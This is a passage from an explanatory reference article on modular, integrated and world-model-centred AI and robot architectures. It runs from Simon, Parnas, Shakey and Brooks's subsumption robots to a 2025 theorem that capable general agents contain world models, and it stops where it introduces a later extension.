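# Modular and integrated AI architectures, and whether integration needs a central world model

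## What counts as modular, integrated and centralised

The architecture of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the plan of its parts and what passes between them. For a system that performs several functions, engineers can give each function its own part and let the parts exchange messages, train one neural network to perform all the functions, or build the system around a single model of the world that every function uses. A real system often fits more than one of these descriptions.

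The example here is a household robot that talks, drives and moves an arm. Its owner asks for the mug of tea on the kitchen counter. The robot has to interpret the request, drive to the kitchen, grip the mug and carry it back without spilling.

### Modules, interfaces and integration

A *module* is a part of a system with its own job, which the rest of the system reaches only through an interface. The *interface* is the agreed form in which one module passes information to another. The robot's vision module might send its driving module a list of objects with their positions, while its speech module sends a line of text. Two networks can also exchange an *embedding*, a vector of numbers that a network uses internally to represent an input. Modules are *loosely coupled* if engineers can change or replace one without changing the others. If fitting a new arm requires engineers to rewrite the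 driving program, the arm and driving modules are tightly coupled, even if the design diagram shows them as separate. Thórisson (2007), in *Integrated A.I. systems*, even counts two components with a permanent one-to-one coupling as a single component.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* measures modularity by how far people can break a system into interacting parts and understand each part separately. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) measures it by how strong the connections are within subsystems and how weak they are between them. Modularity is a matter of degree on both measures, but they can give different results because a trained network may contain densely connected clusters that nobody understands.

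*Integration* is the degree to which each function has access to what the others perceive, learn or decide, and acts on it. For example, a robot whose wheels slow down when its arm's sensors register a full mug is integrated in that respect. Separate modules can be highly integrated if their interfaces carry enough information, while a single network would be barely integrated if the parts that handle speech and the arm shared no connections.

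A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps what a system has observed and its goal to its next action. *End-to-end training* means training all stages of a system together on the final task, so that errors at the output lead to adjustments in every stage. After a spill, it would adjust the robot's vision, driving and grip together. If the stages were trained separately, the vision module would learn from labelled pictures of mugs, and a spill would not change it. A network trained end to end can still contain modules, along with a routing function that selects which ones process a given input.

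### Why engineers split systems

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, where good insulation separates the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature varies between cubicles at the start, several hours later each room is close to one temperature and needs only one thermometer, though the rooms still differ from each other. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Simon concluded from the mathematics of such systems that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

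The robot has some of this structure. The joints of the arm must adjust to one another constantly during a grip, but controlling the wheels requires only a few summary facts about the arm, such as whether it is extended and how much it carries. An interface that passes on those facts plays the same role as the single thermometer. Simon cautioned that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small fraction of all conceivable systems, even if they are common in nature. In his economic example, one subsystem, consumption, has strong links to most of the others. The robot's battery is similarly linked to most of the robot's other parts.

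Simon also told a parable about two watchmakers who make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers telephoning. One has to start again from single parts after every interruption, while the other builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. Simon estimated that if there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of interruption as each part is added, the first man takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000. Engineers who can finish and test the robot's speech before they start on its arm have the same advantage as the second watchmaker.

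This leaves open where to divide a system into modules. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program. The program takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by moving words from front to back, and lists the results alphabetically. The conventional division made each processing step a module: input, rotation, sorting and output. All the modules relied on the same tables in memory, so changing how the program stored its lines meant changing every module. In Parnas's alternative, each module hid a design decision from the others. Only one module handled storage, and the others called its functions to get characters, so the same change affected only that module.

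He expected three benefits from modular programming: separate groups can work with little communication, one module can change drastically without changes to the others, and people can study the system one piece at a time. He also remarked that the two versions might be identical once assembled into running code. The division he cared about was in the work assignments and interfaces, so a system can be modular for its builders but much less so when it runs. A common robot design, the chain of perception, prediction, planning and control, is also divided by processing steps, which he advised against.

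*The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) distinguishes two kinds of module in a modular design. Decisions inside a "hidden" module affect no other module, while "visible" modules embody design rules that the designers of other modules must follow. The format of the robot's object list is a design rule, and the network that recognises mugs can stay hidden behind it. Designers may replace a hidden module when something better comes along, and Clark and Baldwin put a value on this freedom by treating it as a financial option.

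Modularity is valuable because engineers can keep an improvement to one part without accepting a worse version of another. Suppose they try a new version of each of the robot's three functions, and each version is equally likely to add or lose one point of performance. If they can keep or reject each version separately, they expect to gain half a point per function, or 1.5 points in total. If they must accept or reject all three together, they expect to gain only 0.75 points, because they often have to take bad versions with good ones or reject both. Clark and Baldwin weigh such gains against the cost of creating the modular architecture.

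Baldwin and Clark also described six "operators", or moves that a modular design permits. In Salatiello's summary, splitting breaks a problem into simpler ones, substituting swaps in an upgraded module, augmenting adds a module, excluding removes one, porting reuses one in a new system, and inverting creates better design rules that use existing modules more efficiently. For example, if speech, driving and arm each had their own code for finding a position in the house, engineers might invert the design by replacing that code with one shared positioning service. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) lists the general purposes of modularity as making complexity manageable, allowing parallel work and accommodating future uncertainty.

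Modularity also makes it easier to gather training data for systems that learn. Speech recordings, driving logs and demonstrations of gripping can come from different places, so nobody has to record a robot doing all three at once. Engineers can test the vision module on labelled images and trace a fault to it. They can also reuse a large trained model, and Salatiello lists needing less further training as one of the two main motives for modular AI today. The robot's builders might use a ready-made language model as an *orchestrator*, the component that divides a task and sends the parts to tools or other agents.

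### What splitting costs

An interface carries only what its designers thought the receiver would need. Salatiello lists this as a benefit, because a module that receives only relevant information ignores irrelevant variation. But the designers have to decide in advance what is relevant. If the object list has fields for "mug" and "position" but none for "full to the brim", the driving module cannot allow for how full the mug is, even though the camera captured it. Uncertainty is also lost if the vision module is 60 percent confident that it has identified the right mug but the interface has room only for a name.

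Errors also accumulate along a chain. Suppose the request passes through five stages (hearing, finding the mug, predicting, planning, gripping) and each is right 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and no later stage corrects them, the whole chain is right 0.98⁵ of the time, or about 90 percent. If all five stages instead fail on the same occasions, such as when the kitchen is dark, the chain is still right 98 percent of the time. Correcting errors at later stages helps more reliably. For example, if the gripper closes on nothing, the system can look for the mug again.

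Modules can also conflict. For example, a robot can tip over if its driving module chooses the fastest route while its arm module extends the arm early to save time. Each choice is sensible by that module's own measure, so neither module's tests would catch an error.

Splitting a program into modules can also make it run more slowly. Parnas warned that this would happen to his preferred design if every request to another module went through an elaborate procedure call, and he proposed tools that would merge the modules in the finished code. Thórisson objected more broadly, arguing that general-purpose intelligence rests on many different, tightly integrated mechanisms and that researchers should treat integrating them as a fundamental problem in itself.

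### World models and records of the present

A *world model* predicts how the state of the environment will change after a given action. Mathematically, it is a transition function, P(s′|s,a), which gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ if the system takes action a in state s. For example, if s is a robot moving with a full mug in its gripper, the model might give a spill a probability of 0.3 if the robot turns sharply and 0.01 if it turns gently. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) count any approximation of the true transition function as a world model if its error stays within a fixed bound. A world model can therefore be wrong in detail, and *World Models* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes a world model from a perfect simulator.

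A *state representation* records how things are now but doesn't predict what an action would change. The robot's map of the house and a note that the mug is on the counter are both examples. Richens and colleagues exclude such records from their definition of a world model, but usage varies. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) covers research that applies "world model" to a mapping from a network's internal activity to the position on an Othello board. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds two senses in the literature, one centred on understanding the present situation and the other on predicting future ones, and gives priority to understanding. Planning requires prediction, because a record of the mug's position is not enough to rank two ways of carrying it.

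The prediction must also depend on the action. *World Models* uses this requirement to distinguish a world model, which can predict what would happen if the system turned left instead of right, from a generic predictive model. Software that only continues a video of the kitchen can't compare the two turns because it doesn't take an action as input.

Building a state and predicting from it are separate operations, which *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) calls state estimation and state transition. Some video models keep no separate state and use the whole sequence of past observations instead. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) points out that either operation can fail on its own. A robot that mistakes a full mug of tea for an empty one will predict badly even if its physics is perfect. A robot that sees the tea but doesn't understand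 how it sloshes will also predict badly, but needs a different fix. The formal definition in *OpenWorldLib* (2026) adds two functions to the transition model, one for the probability of an observation in a given state and one for the reward from an action. The paper also warns that much research satisfies these formulas without serving the purpose of a world model.

With these definitions in hand, three things that people often run together come apart:

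- One network. A single policy can turn camera images and speech directly into words, wheel speeds and arm movements. It may have no separate component that predicts anything.
- One shared state. Three independent programs can read and write the same database of objects and positions. They then agree on where the mug is, and none of them need predict what a sharp turn will do to it.
- One world model. A predictor of spills can consist of several networks, and it can serve the arm alone while speech and driving run without it.

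World models can also be explicit or implicit. An *explicit* world model is a separate component that engineers built or trained to predict. An *implicit* one is predictive information that researchers can recover from a system not built around such a component, so the single policy in the list might contain one. A *central world model* is one world model that all functions of a system read, update and plan with. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to the idea of world models, arguing that the world is its own best model.

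### Five requirements for a central world model

*A Step Toward World Models* (2025) describes the definition of a world model as unsettled, and "central" is also vague. The five requirements below are this reference's own criteria for the cases that follow, not a standard from the field.

1. One shared state. Every function works from the same current record. How much the record must hold depends on the questions that the functions put to it. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a drawer, where a record that serves to decide whether it will open can omit the texture but must keep the possibility of a latch. A logo on a cup is irrelevant to spilling and essential for identifying a chemical. If each of the robot's three functions distinguishes 100 situations, the joint record has to distinguish up to a million. Fast arm control and slow conversation must keep it current at the same time,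 and training it calls for recordings in which sound, images, wheel motion and touch line up in time.

2. One action space. An *action space* is the set of all actions open to a system at a given moment, and here it must contain combinations, such as "turn left while lowering the arm and saying nothing". The number of combinations is the product of the separate numbers. Separate data sets for speech, driving and gripping contain few or none of these combinations, so the system needs joint trials or well-founded assumptions about which actions leave each other alone.

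3. Prediction of consequences. The model must estimate P(s′|s,a) for those combined actions. With a million states and 1,000 actions a complete table would have 10¹⁵ entries, so any usable model has to generalise from a small share of the cases. It needs records of actions with their results, bad ones included, since a robot that has only ever turned gently has little evidence about sharp turns. Size is no guarantee. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), neither larger networks nor longer predicted sequences imply better world modelling.

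4. One way of choosing between actions. The predicted outcomes need a common scale, on which a late answer, a longer route and a spilled mug can be weighed against each other. The system then picks the action with the highest expected value, Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′), where V is the worth of each outcome. This asks for a search through possible plans, and for evidence of what people prefer across functions. Scores for speech alone and driving alone do not give the exchange rate between them.

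5. Corrections that reach every function. If the arm finds that the mug is too hot to carry safely, speech should stop promising it and driving should drop the trip. That much needs only a quick update of the shared state. If the robot has been wrong about mugs in general, the predictor itself must change, and every function that relies on it changes too. Engineers then have to retest them all, which gives up part of what they gained by hiding decisions inside modules. They also need feedback that shows whether the record, the prediction or the choice was at fault.

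### Planning together and planning alone

If speech, driving and the arm each have ten possible actions, the robot has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 joint actions at each step and 1,000³, or a billion, joint plans over three steps. If each function plans alone, it has 10³ = 1,000 three-step plans, so the three together examine 3,000. Simon gave a similar example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A blind search tries fifty billion billion combinations on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial is set correctly, the search takes only about 500 tries.

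Planning each of the three functions separately works as well as planning them together if each function's actions affect only its own part of the state, the value of the whole is the sum of the values of the parts, and the functions do not compete for anything limited, such as battery charge or floor space. The best joint plan is then the three best separate plans combined. Reading out the weather forecast while driving down an empty hall nearly meets these conditions.

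Carrying tea does not. Suppose driving fast is worth 3 points and driving slowly 1, while stretching out the arm early is worth 1 and keeping it tucked in 0. Fast driving with the arm out tips the robot over, at a cost of 10. The totals are:

| | Arm tucked in | Arm stretched out |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 3 | −6 |
| Drive slowly | 1 | 2 |

When driving and the arm are planned separately, the choices are "fast" for driving and "out" for the arm, which together give the worst result in the table. A joint planner finds the combination with a value of 3.

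Modules can do much better than −6 with a single message. If the driving module plans first and sends "fast", the arm stays tucked in and the robot gets the 3, with the same amount of computation as separate searches. If the arm module plans first, the driving module can only respond by slowing down, and the robot gets 2. The result now depends on the order in which the modules plan, and no order is right for every task.

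Engineers can also limit joint planning to the functions that interact. Driving and arm movement together have 100 joint actions and a million three-step plans. Planning speech separately adds 1,000, for a total of 1,001,000, about a thousandth of the billion plans for all three functions together. But which functions interact may change. Once the owner asks the robot to warn her before it reaches past her, speech and arm movement affect each other too, and a planner that always treats speech as separate may start the movement before the warning.

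## Shakey's map and Brooks's robots without one

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California built and programmed Shakey, a wheeled robot, between 1966 and 1972. All its programs worked from one symbolic description of a few rooms. In 1986 Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a mobile robot control system that had no such description. The two designs were the first direct contrast between robots with and without a central world model, although nobody ran them on the same task.

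### One symbolic model of the rooms

Shakey had a television camera, a range-finder, touch sensors and a radio link to a large computer. It had no arm, but it could push boxes. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the team's reports on the second version, from 1971. That version's world model was a list of statements in formal logic. One statement gave the robot's coordinates, and others recorded which room a box was in, which rooms a door joined and whether the door was open. The first version had kept both a grid map and a list of statements, but the team dropped the map so that they would have only one model to maintain.

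A planning program called STRIPS used this list directly. For each action, it had a description of when the action was possible and what it would change. For example, blocking a door with a box removes the statement that the door is unblocked and adds the statement that this box blocks it. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions whose combined changes would make the goal true. The descriptions amount to a world model because they predict the state after each action, although they predict a single certain outcome, whereas P(s′|s,a) allows several.

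The team stored each finished plan, with the expected effects of its steps, in a structure called a triangle table. A program called PLANEX then ran and monitored the steps. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) later proposed a general robot programming language based on the same structure.

Each step of a plan ran a ready-made routine that checked the model before every move. In an early design for the routine that takes Shakey into the next room, if the robot is in front of an open door, the program drives it through. If the robot is near the door but the model has no record of whether the door is open, the program takes a picture. If the robot isn't near the door, the program drives it there. The program checks the conditions again after each move, so a failed move usually leads to another attempt. In the finished system, a line of such a routine could run three times by default before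 the routine returned control to the program that had called it.

With few exceptions, Shakey's routines did not return answers or error messages to one another. If the robot bumped into a box, the routine that was running added the box's position to the model, and the program that had called the routine had to check the model before going on. The team accepted some repeated computation in exchange for this simple way of recovering from errors.

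Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) describes the dominant robot design of the period as "sense-plan-act", in which information flows one way from sensors to world model to plan to motors. Shakey's planner fits that description, but the robot's routines do not, because they took new pictures and corrected the model while a plan was running.

### Why the model was hard to keep true

Moravec (1998) writes in *ROBOT* that on a very good day, Shakey could plan and carry out a task of driving between places and pushing blocks "over a period of hours". He does not separate computing time from driving time. The team's reports describe the robot as moving very slowly. Its route-finder chose the path with the fewest straight legs instead of the shortest path, to save both computing and driving time.

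A single action could make many statements in Shakey's model false. When Shakey moved, its recorded coordinates had to change, and so did any statement that it was next to a box. The programmer of the driving routine could not foresee every such statement, so the team made each routine responsible only for a fixed set of basic facts, such as positions and door states. Every other statement carried a list of the basic facts it depended on. When a program fetched the statement, the system checked that those facts were still in the model and deleted the statement if they were not.

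Position errors also built up as the robot drove. Shakey's model included an estimate of the uncertainty in its position, and when this grew too large, a vision routine looked for a doorway or a corner and corrected the coordinates. But mechanical play in the camera mount made the corrected heading accurate to only about 5 degrees. An error of 5 degrees takes a robot about a foot off course after 12 feet of driving. The routine that located boxes worked only if the robot's own position was known to within about a foot, so errors in the robot's position could cause errors in the boxes' recorded positions.

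The researchers made the surroundings as easy for Shakey to see as they could. They painted the boxes and wedges plain red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings and used evenly spaced ceiling lights to remove most shadows. Even so, the programs took pictures only to answer particular questions, such as whether a path was clear, and never analysed a whole scene.

If someone had moved a box while Shakey was looking elsewhere, its model would have stayed wrong until the robot photographed the spot or hit something. Nilsson's collection treats this as tolerable because acting on a false entry often exposes the error. That works for a slow robot among boxes, but near a staircase the robot might discover the error only by falling.

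Shakey met the requirement of one shared state more fully than many later systems, though only within the small world its statements could describe. It also predicted the consequences of actions, but without probabilities. It only partly met the requirement of one action space, because its planner, STRIPS, arranged actions from a single list in sequence and never combined them. STRIPS looked for a plan that reached the goal and had no common scale for weighing a delay against a damaged box. Every routine received corrections to the current state, but a failed push did not change the planner's description of pushing.

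### Allen's layers

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) lists Shakey among the robots whose builders divided the work into successive stages of sensing, mapping, planning and execution. He objects that such a robot cannot run until every stage exists, and that changing one stage can force changes in its neighbours. He also thinks it is a mistake to build a special world in which a robot's models can be exact.

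Brooks's alternative divides the system by behaviour. Engineers first build a complete controller for one simple behaviour, test it and leave it unchanged. They then add a second layer to produce a more demanding behaviour. This layer can read signals inside the first and replace some of them. Brooks called this a *subsumption architecture* because higher layers subsume, or take over, the roles of lower ones. Each layer consists of small programs joined by one-way "wires", with no shared memory and no central controller.

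The robot on which he tried this, known as Allen, was about 17 inches across and had 12 sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes. Like Shakey, it relied on a computer elsewhere for most of its processing. Brooks described three layers:

- Layer 0 keeps the robot away from objects. One program turns the sonar readings into a list of obstacles around the robot. A second treats each obstacle as a repelling force that falls with the square of distance, so an object one metre away pushes four times as hard as one at two metres, and adds the forces together. If the total is large enough, a third program steers the robot away. A separate program stops the robot if something is directly ahead.
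- Layer 1 makes it wander. About every ten seconds a program picks a new heading. Another adds this heading, as if it were a pull, to the repelling force already computed in layer 0, and sends the result to the motors in place of layer 0's own command.
- Layer 2 makes it explore. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this layer blocks wandering, looks for a long stretch of free space and sends headings towards it. These headings replace the random ones, but still pass through the layer 1 program that bends them around obstacles.

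A higher layer can *inhibit* an output, so that messages on that wire are lost for a set time, or *suppress* an input, replacing the usual messages with its own. If the higher layer doesn't produce a message in time, the lower layer's messages get through and the robot still avoids obstacles. Layer 2's path-following program needs no information about a person stepping into the way, because the obstacle program changes the robot's course and layer 2 then measures how far the robot has actually travelled.

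Allen spent a few hours driving around a laboratory and a machine room without artificial lighting or painted blocks. With only layer 0 running, it hit nothing, although Brooks noted that the people moving around it had been careful to go slowly. Two people could herd it through a doorway by walking towards it. With layer 2 running, it reached its chosen spot even when people made it detour. These were demonstrations, not a controlled comparison, but they included moving people, a problem Brooks said earlier projects had tended to put off indefinitely.

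Brooks and his colleagues used the same method for walking. Genghis, a six-legged robot, had sensors and simple behaviours for each leg, and no central controller directed its gait. Its eight layers began with standing up and simple walking, then added abilities such as balancing forces, lifting a leg over an obstacle and finally prowling. This approach suits rough ground because a leg can respond to an obstacle it touches without a map of the whole surface.

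### The world as its own model

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks turned the engineering method into a general argument. A symbolic model takes time to build and may be false by the time a robot uses it. A robot that senses its surroundings again before each action has no old description to correct, which is the reasoning behind his slogan that the world is its own best model. Each behaviour can get the few facts it needs directly from the sensors, so the designer does not have to reconcile every reading in one central description.

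Brooks also argued that perception and movement evolved as the foundation for human-like intelligence, so researchers should begin with them instead of symbolic reasoning. Designers of a physical robot have to test all its parts together in real conditions. An observer may see purpose or planning in what the robot does, even though none of its parts contains a plan. Brooks had already suggested in his 1986 paper that complicated behaviour can come from a simple controller in a complicated environment.

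That paper was more moderate about maps than the slogan suggests. It listed eight levels of competence, with map-building and route planning at level 3, just above what Allen could do, and called map making "of crucial importance" for a useful robot. Brooks objected there to making every sensor feed one central description before the robot could act. Richens and colleagues later opposed the stronger claim with a theorem about what capable general agents must contain.

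### Tasks that need memory or foresight

A robot can rely on sensing again only if its sensors can detect what matters. A smooth wall can reflect a sonar pulse away from the robot, so the wall can disappear from the readings. Gat points out that it helps if the robot remembers that a wall was in front of it a moment ago. The household robot has the same problem when it leaves the kitchen. Its sensors can't detect the mug from the hall, so it has to remember where the mug is or search every room again.

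Even Allen used some memory. Its exploring layer stored a chosen destination and added up the robot's movements since it had last looked, because obstacles could push it off course. This record was short-lived, stayed inside one layer and did not correct for slipping wheels. If a sonar error put the destination beyond a wall, the pull towards it and the push from the wall could nearly cancel out. The robot then sat still until layer 2 detected that it was idle and looked for a new destination. A map showing the wall could have ruled out that destination in advance.

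Foresight matters most when a mistake is hard to undo. A robot that drifts slightly to the left can correct its course after the next sonar reading, but one that turns sharply with a full mug can detect the spill only after it happens. A designer could prevent this spill without any prediction at run time by adding a rule to turn gently whenever the gripper holds something. But the designer would then be doing the predicting, and would have to do it again for a tray of glasses or a wet floor. The order of actions can matter too. A robot that pushes a box aside may block the only door it needs later, and Shakey's planner could take that into account because its action descriptions listed blocking a door as an effect.

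The other difficulty is deciding which layer should take priority when two conflict. Three layers have 3 pairs that might conflict, Genghis's eight have 28, and twenty would have 190. A fixed ranking settles every conflict, but the right priority can depend on the task. A moving robot should usually avoid contact, but it has to touch a mug to grip it. Shakey's programmers had met a small version of this problem. The robot normally would not move while a touch sensor registered contact, so its pushing routine had to switch that reflex off.

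Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, whom Gat quotes at length, reported in 1991 that their experiments showed lower behaviours sometimes ought to override higher ones. They also found subsumption "not sufficiently modular". Because upper layers interfered with the internal signals of lower ones, a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle could force them to redesign the whole controller. Leaving finished layers alone avoids this problem only until something like the wheels has to change. In the terms used here, Brooks's layers are not modules, because other layers bypass their interfaces.

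Brooks's answer was to reduce or remove the messages between behaviours and let the behaviours "communicate through the world". For example, the household robot's arm could start reaching whenever its sensors detect that the wheels have stopped, without a message from the driving module. But the wheels also stop when a person crosses the hall, and the arm would then reach at the wrong time. Hartley and Pipitone found the idea useful only in a few cases, because very similar states of the world could require different actions depending on the context.

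Herbert, a robot built to find and collect soda cans in offices, was the most ambitious test of subsumption. In 1998, Gat called its abilities impressive but found no record of it completing the whole task without a fault, and he thought no later subsumption robot had matched it. He compared it with Tooth, a small robot from 1989 that gathered foam cups and ran dozens of trials without failing. Tooth also had layers, but its higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results.

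Some points favour Brooks. Gat acknowledged that Herbert's task was much harder than Tooth's, because Herbert found its cans with a vision system. He also noted that Hartley and Pipitone had criticised subsumption as an engineering method and had not tested it as a theory of human intelligence. The architecture also allows memory inside a layer. These points support simple behaviours as a foundation, but they do not show how a growing set of them would handle a task like fetching tea, which involves remembering places and avoiding irreversible mistakes.

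Allen fails most of the five requirements, largely by design. Its layers share some signals but no common state, and no part of it predicts what an action will do. It meets the requirement of one action space only trivially, because it can only turn and drive. The wiring determines which command reaches the motors, without comparing outcomes. A correction in one layer reaches another only if a wire carries it or if it changes the robot's behavior in a way the other layer's sensors can detect.

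### A slow planner above fast control

Around 1991, at least three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at a compromise with three layers. Gat, who developed one version, explains the division by what each layer stores. The *controller* links sensors to motors and stores as little as possible. The *sequencer* remembers what has happened and chooses which of the controller's behaviours should run. The *deliberator* makes predictions and does slow work such as searching for a route. All three run at the same time, so the robot can avoid a chair while the deliberator is still computing. Jonathan Connell, who had built Herbert, based his version's sequencer on subsumption.

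Several rules keep the slow parts from holding up the fast ones. Each cycle of the controller must finish within a short, fixed time. Anything it stores should expire soon, except what it needs to filter sensor readings, so that a false record can't affect its behaviour for long. It must also detect its own failures, since Gat considered it impossible to write behaviours that never fail on a real robot. The sequencer can then try something else or call the deliberator.

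Gat's example is Alfred, a robot that competed in a 1993 contest. While following a wall, Alfred rejected any sonar reading much longer than the last known distance, so a wall that briefly vanished from the sonar did not make it turn and crash. If it travelled more than two metres without a valid reading, it stopped. When an obstacle was directly ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing left or right, so it passed the choice to the sequencer. Alfred then scanned from side to side over a widening angle until it could move forward. This dealt with a standstill much like Allen's.

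In one event Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had an accurate map but not its starting position. It followed a wall and recorded its turns, and after each turn the deliberator compared the sequence with the map. Once the sequence matched only one place on the map, Alfred had its position and could plan routes to the pot's possible locations. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although it had no sensor that could detect the pot, so people had to tell it when the pot was near. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days.

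Gat stressed that the planning was simple because the maze was small enough for the deliberator to search exhaustively. The organisers also supplied a correct map, and the walls did not move. The event therefore tested how well a robot could use a map, but not how well it could keep one accurate, a problem that had occupied Shakey's team. Gat wrote that the architecture largely ignored learning, sensor processing and world modelling. Some current robots still separate slow and fast components, but use trained networks in place of hand-written programs.

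A three-layer robot like Alfred has a map, but not all of its functions use it. The controller uses fresh sonar readings, the sequencer keeps its own history and the deliberator holds the plan of the maze, so the robot only partly meets the requirement for a single shared state. It has no single action space, since one layer chooses routes, another chooses behaviours and the third sets speeds. Only the deliberator predicts consequences, and only for routes. The layers also divide the choice between actions, and a safety program can stop the robot whatever the plan. Reports of failure pass to higher layers and can lead to a new plan, but Gat describes no way for a collision to correct the map or the route planner's predictions.

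## The proof that capable general agents contain a world model

Brooks's robots did well at tasks that needed little memory or foresight, which left open whether a robot could manage longer and more varied tasks without a world model. In 2025, Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an outsider can work out how the agent's environment behaves from the agent's actions alone. In that sense the agent contains a world model, even if its builders didn't give it one.

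### The agents and goals in the theorem

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) that stay the same over time. The agent sees the full state at every step. Every state must be reachable from every other through some sequence of actions. A home where the robot can refill a spilled mug meets this last condition, but one where it can permanently break the mug does not.

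A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in it. Each sub-goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. "Reach the kitchen, then grip the mug, then return to the living room" has a depth of three. A goal can also include alternatives. In Richens and colleagues' example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault, and it does best by picking the option more likely to work.

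The agent is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns one definite action. It has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot would deliver the tea 80 percent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 has to deliver it at least 72 percent of the time. This definition applies regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

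### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof gives a procedure for questioning such an agent. Suppose a sharp turn with a full mug causes a spill with probability 0.3, and a questioner wants to find this number from the robot's choices alone. The questioner sets a goal that the robot can meet in two ways, both of which require ten sharp turns with a full mug, refilled after every spill. The robot must either flash a light first and then spill at most k times, or beep first and then spill more than k times. The first action commits the robot to one alternative, so the questioner needs to see only that action.

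The number of spills in ten turns follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | At most k spills | More than k spills | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |

As the questioner raises k, the best possible robot switches from the beep to the light at k = 3. It switches there only if the spill probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35. Dividing 3 by the number of turns gives an estimate of 0.3, and a goal with more turns would narrow the range.

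A less capable robot may switch in the wrong place, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. With δ = 0.1, it can pick the worse alternative only when that alternative's chance is at least 90 percent of the better one's. The two chances aren't that close in any row of the table, so the robot still switches at 3. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

The questioner repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state, and the estimates together make up the transition function. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at all goals up to depth n, but Richens and colleagues point out that the proof uses only a small set of those goals. They conclude that learning such a policy means learning the information in an accurate world model.

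### How accurate the model has to be

Each turn in the example adds two sub-goals, one for getting into position and turning and one for the outcome. The opening action adds one more, so 25 turns need a goal of depth 51. In terms of depth, the error in each estimated probability P̂ has this limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error limit is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, at n = 51. At n = 201, which allows 100 trials, it is √(0.5/180), or about 0.053. Halving the limit therefore takes about four times the depth. Richens and colleagues show that when δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to δ/√n + 1/n.

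Greater depth can also make up for frequent failure. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it does so on goals up to depth 451, the limit for P = 0.5 is again 0.105. Even rare success at very long goals requires considerable information about the environment.

The limit is much less useful for rare events. If a gentle turn causes a spill with probability 0.01, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 51 could be off by 0.021, about twice that probability. It might choose as if gentle turns never caused spills. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn every unlikely transition, but some of these, such as a fall down the stairs, are the ones an owner would most want a robot to predict.

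### Goals that end after one step

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no world model. Even if it is optimal at every goal that ends one step after its first action, its policy can't be used to bound any transition probability.

This is because the agent only has to pick the best action, and many different sets of probabilities lead to the same pick. A robot that has to avoid a spill on its next move should turn gently if the risk is 0.3 for a sharp turn and 0.01 for a gentle one, and also if the risks are 0.9 and 0.8. In the extreme case, every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal and we can't infer from the agent's choices how likely those effects are.

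Allen's obstacle-avoiding layer was close to this kind of agent, so the two results are compatible with Brooks's success at simple reactive control. They count against his broader claim that robots can do without models, because a household task such as fetching tea has several sub-goals that depend on one another.

### A test on agents that already had models

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the proof's questioning procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

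With questions up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. For the most experienced agents, the error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience.

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still gave accurate results for agents whose average failure rate was low. This is encouraging, because a real agent is likely to be good at many goals and very bad at a few.

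However, the agents were model-based, meaning that each one learned a table of transitions and planned with it. The procedure had no access to the table, so the experiment fairly tests whether questioning an agent can recover a model it already has. It does not test whether a network trained without a separate model acquires one. Researchers who probe networks for board positions or maps look for evidence of this more directly.

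### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

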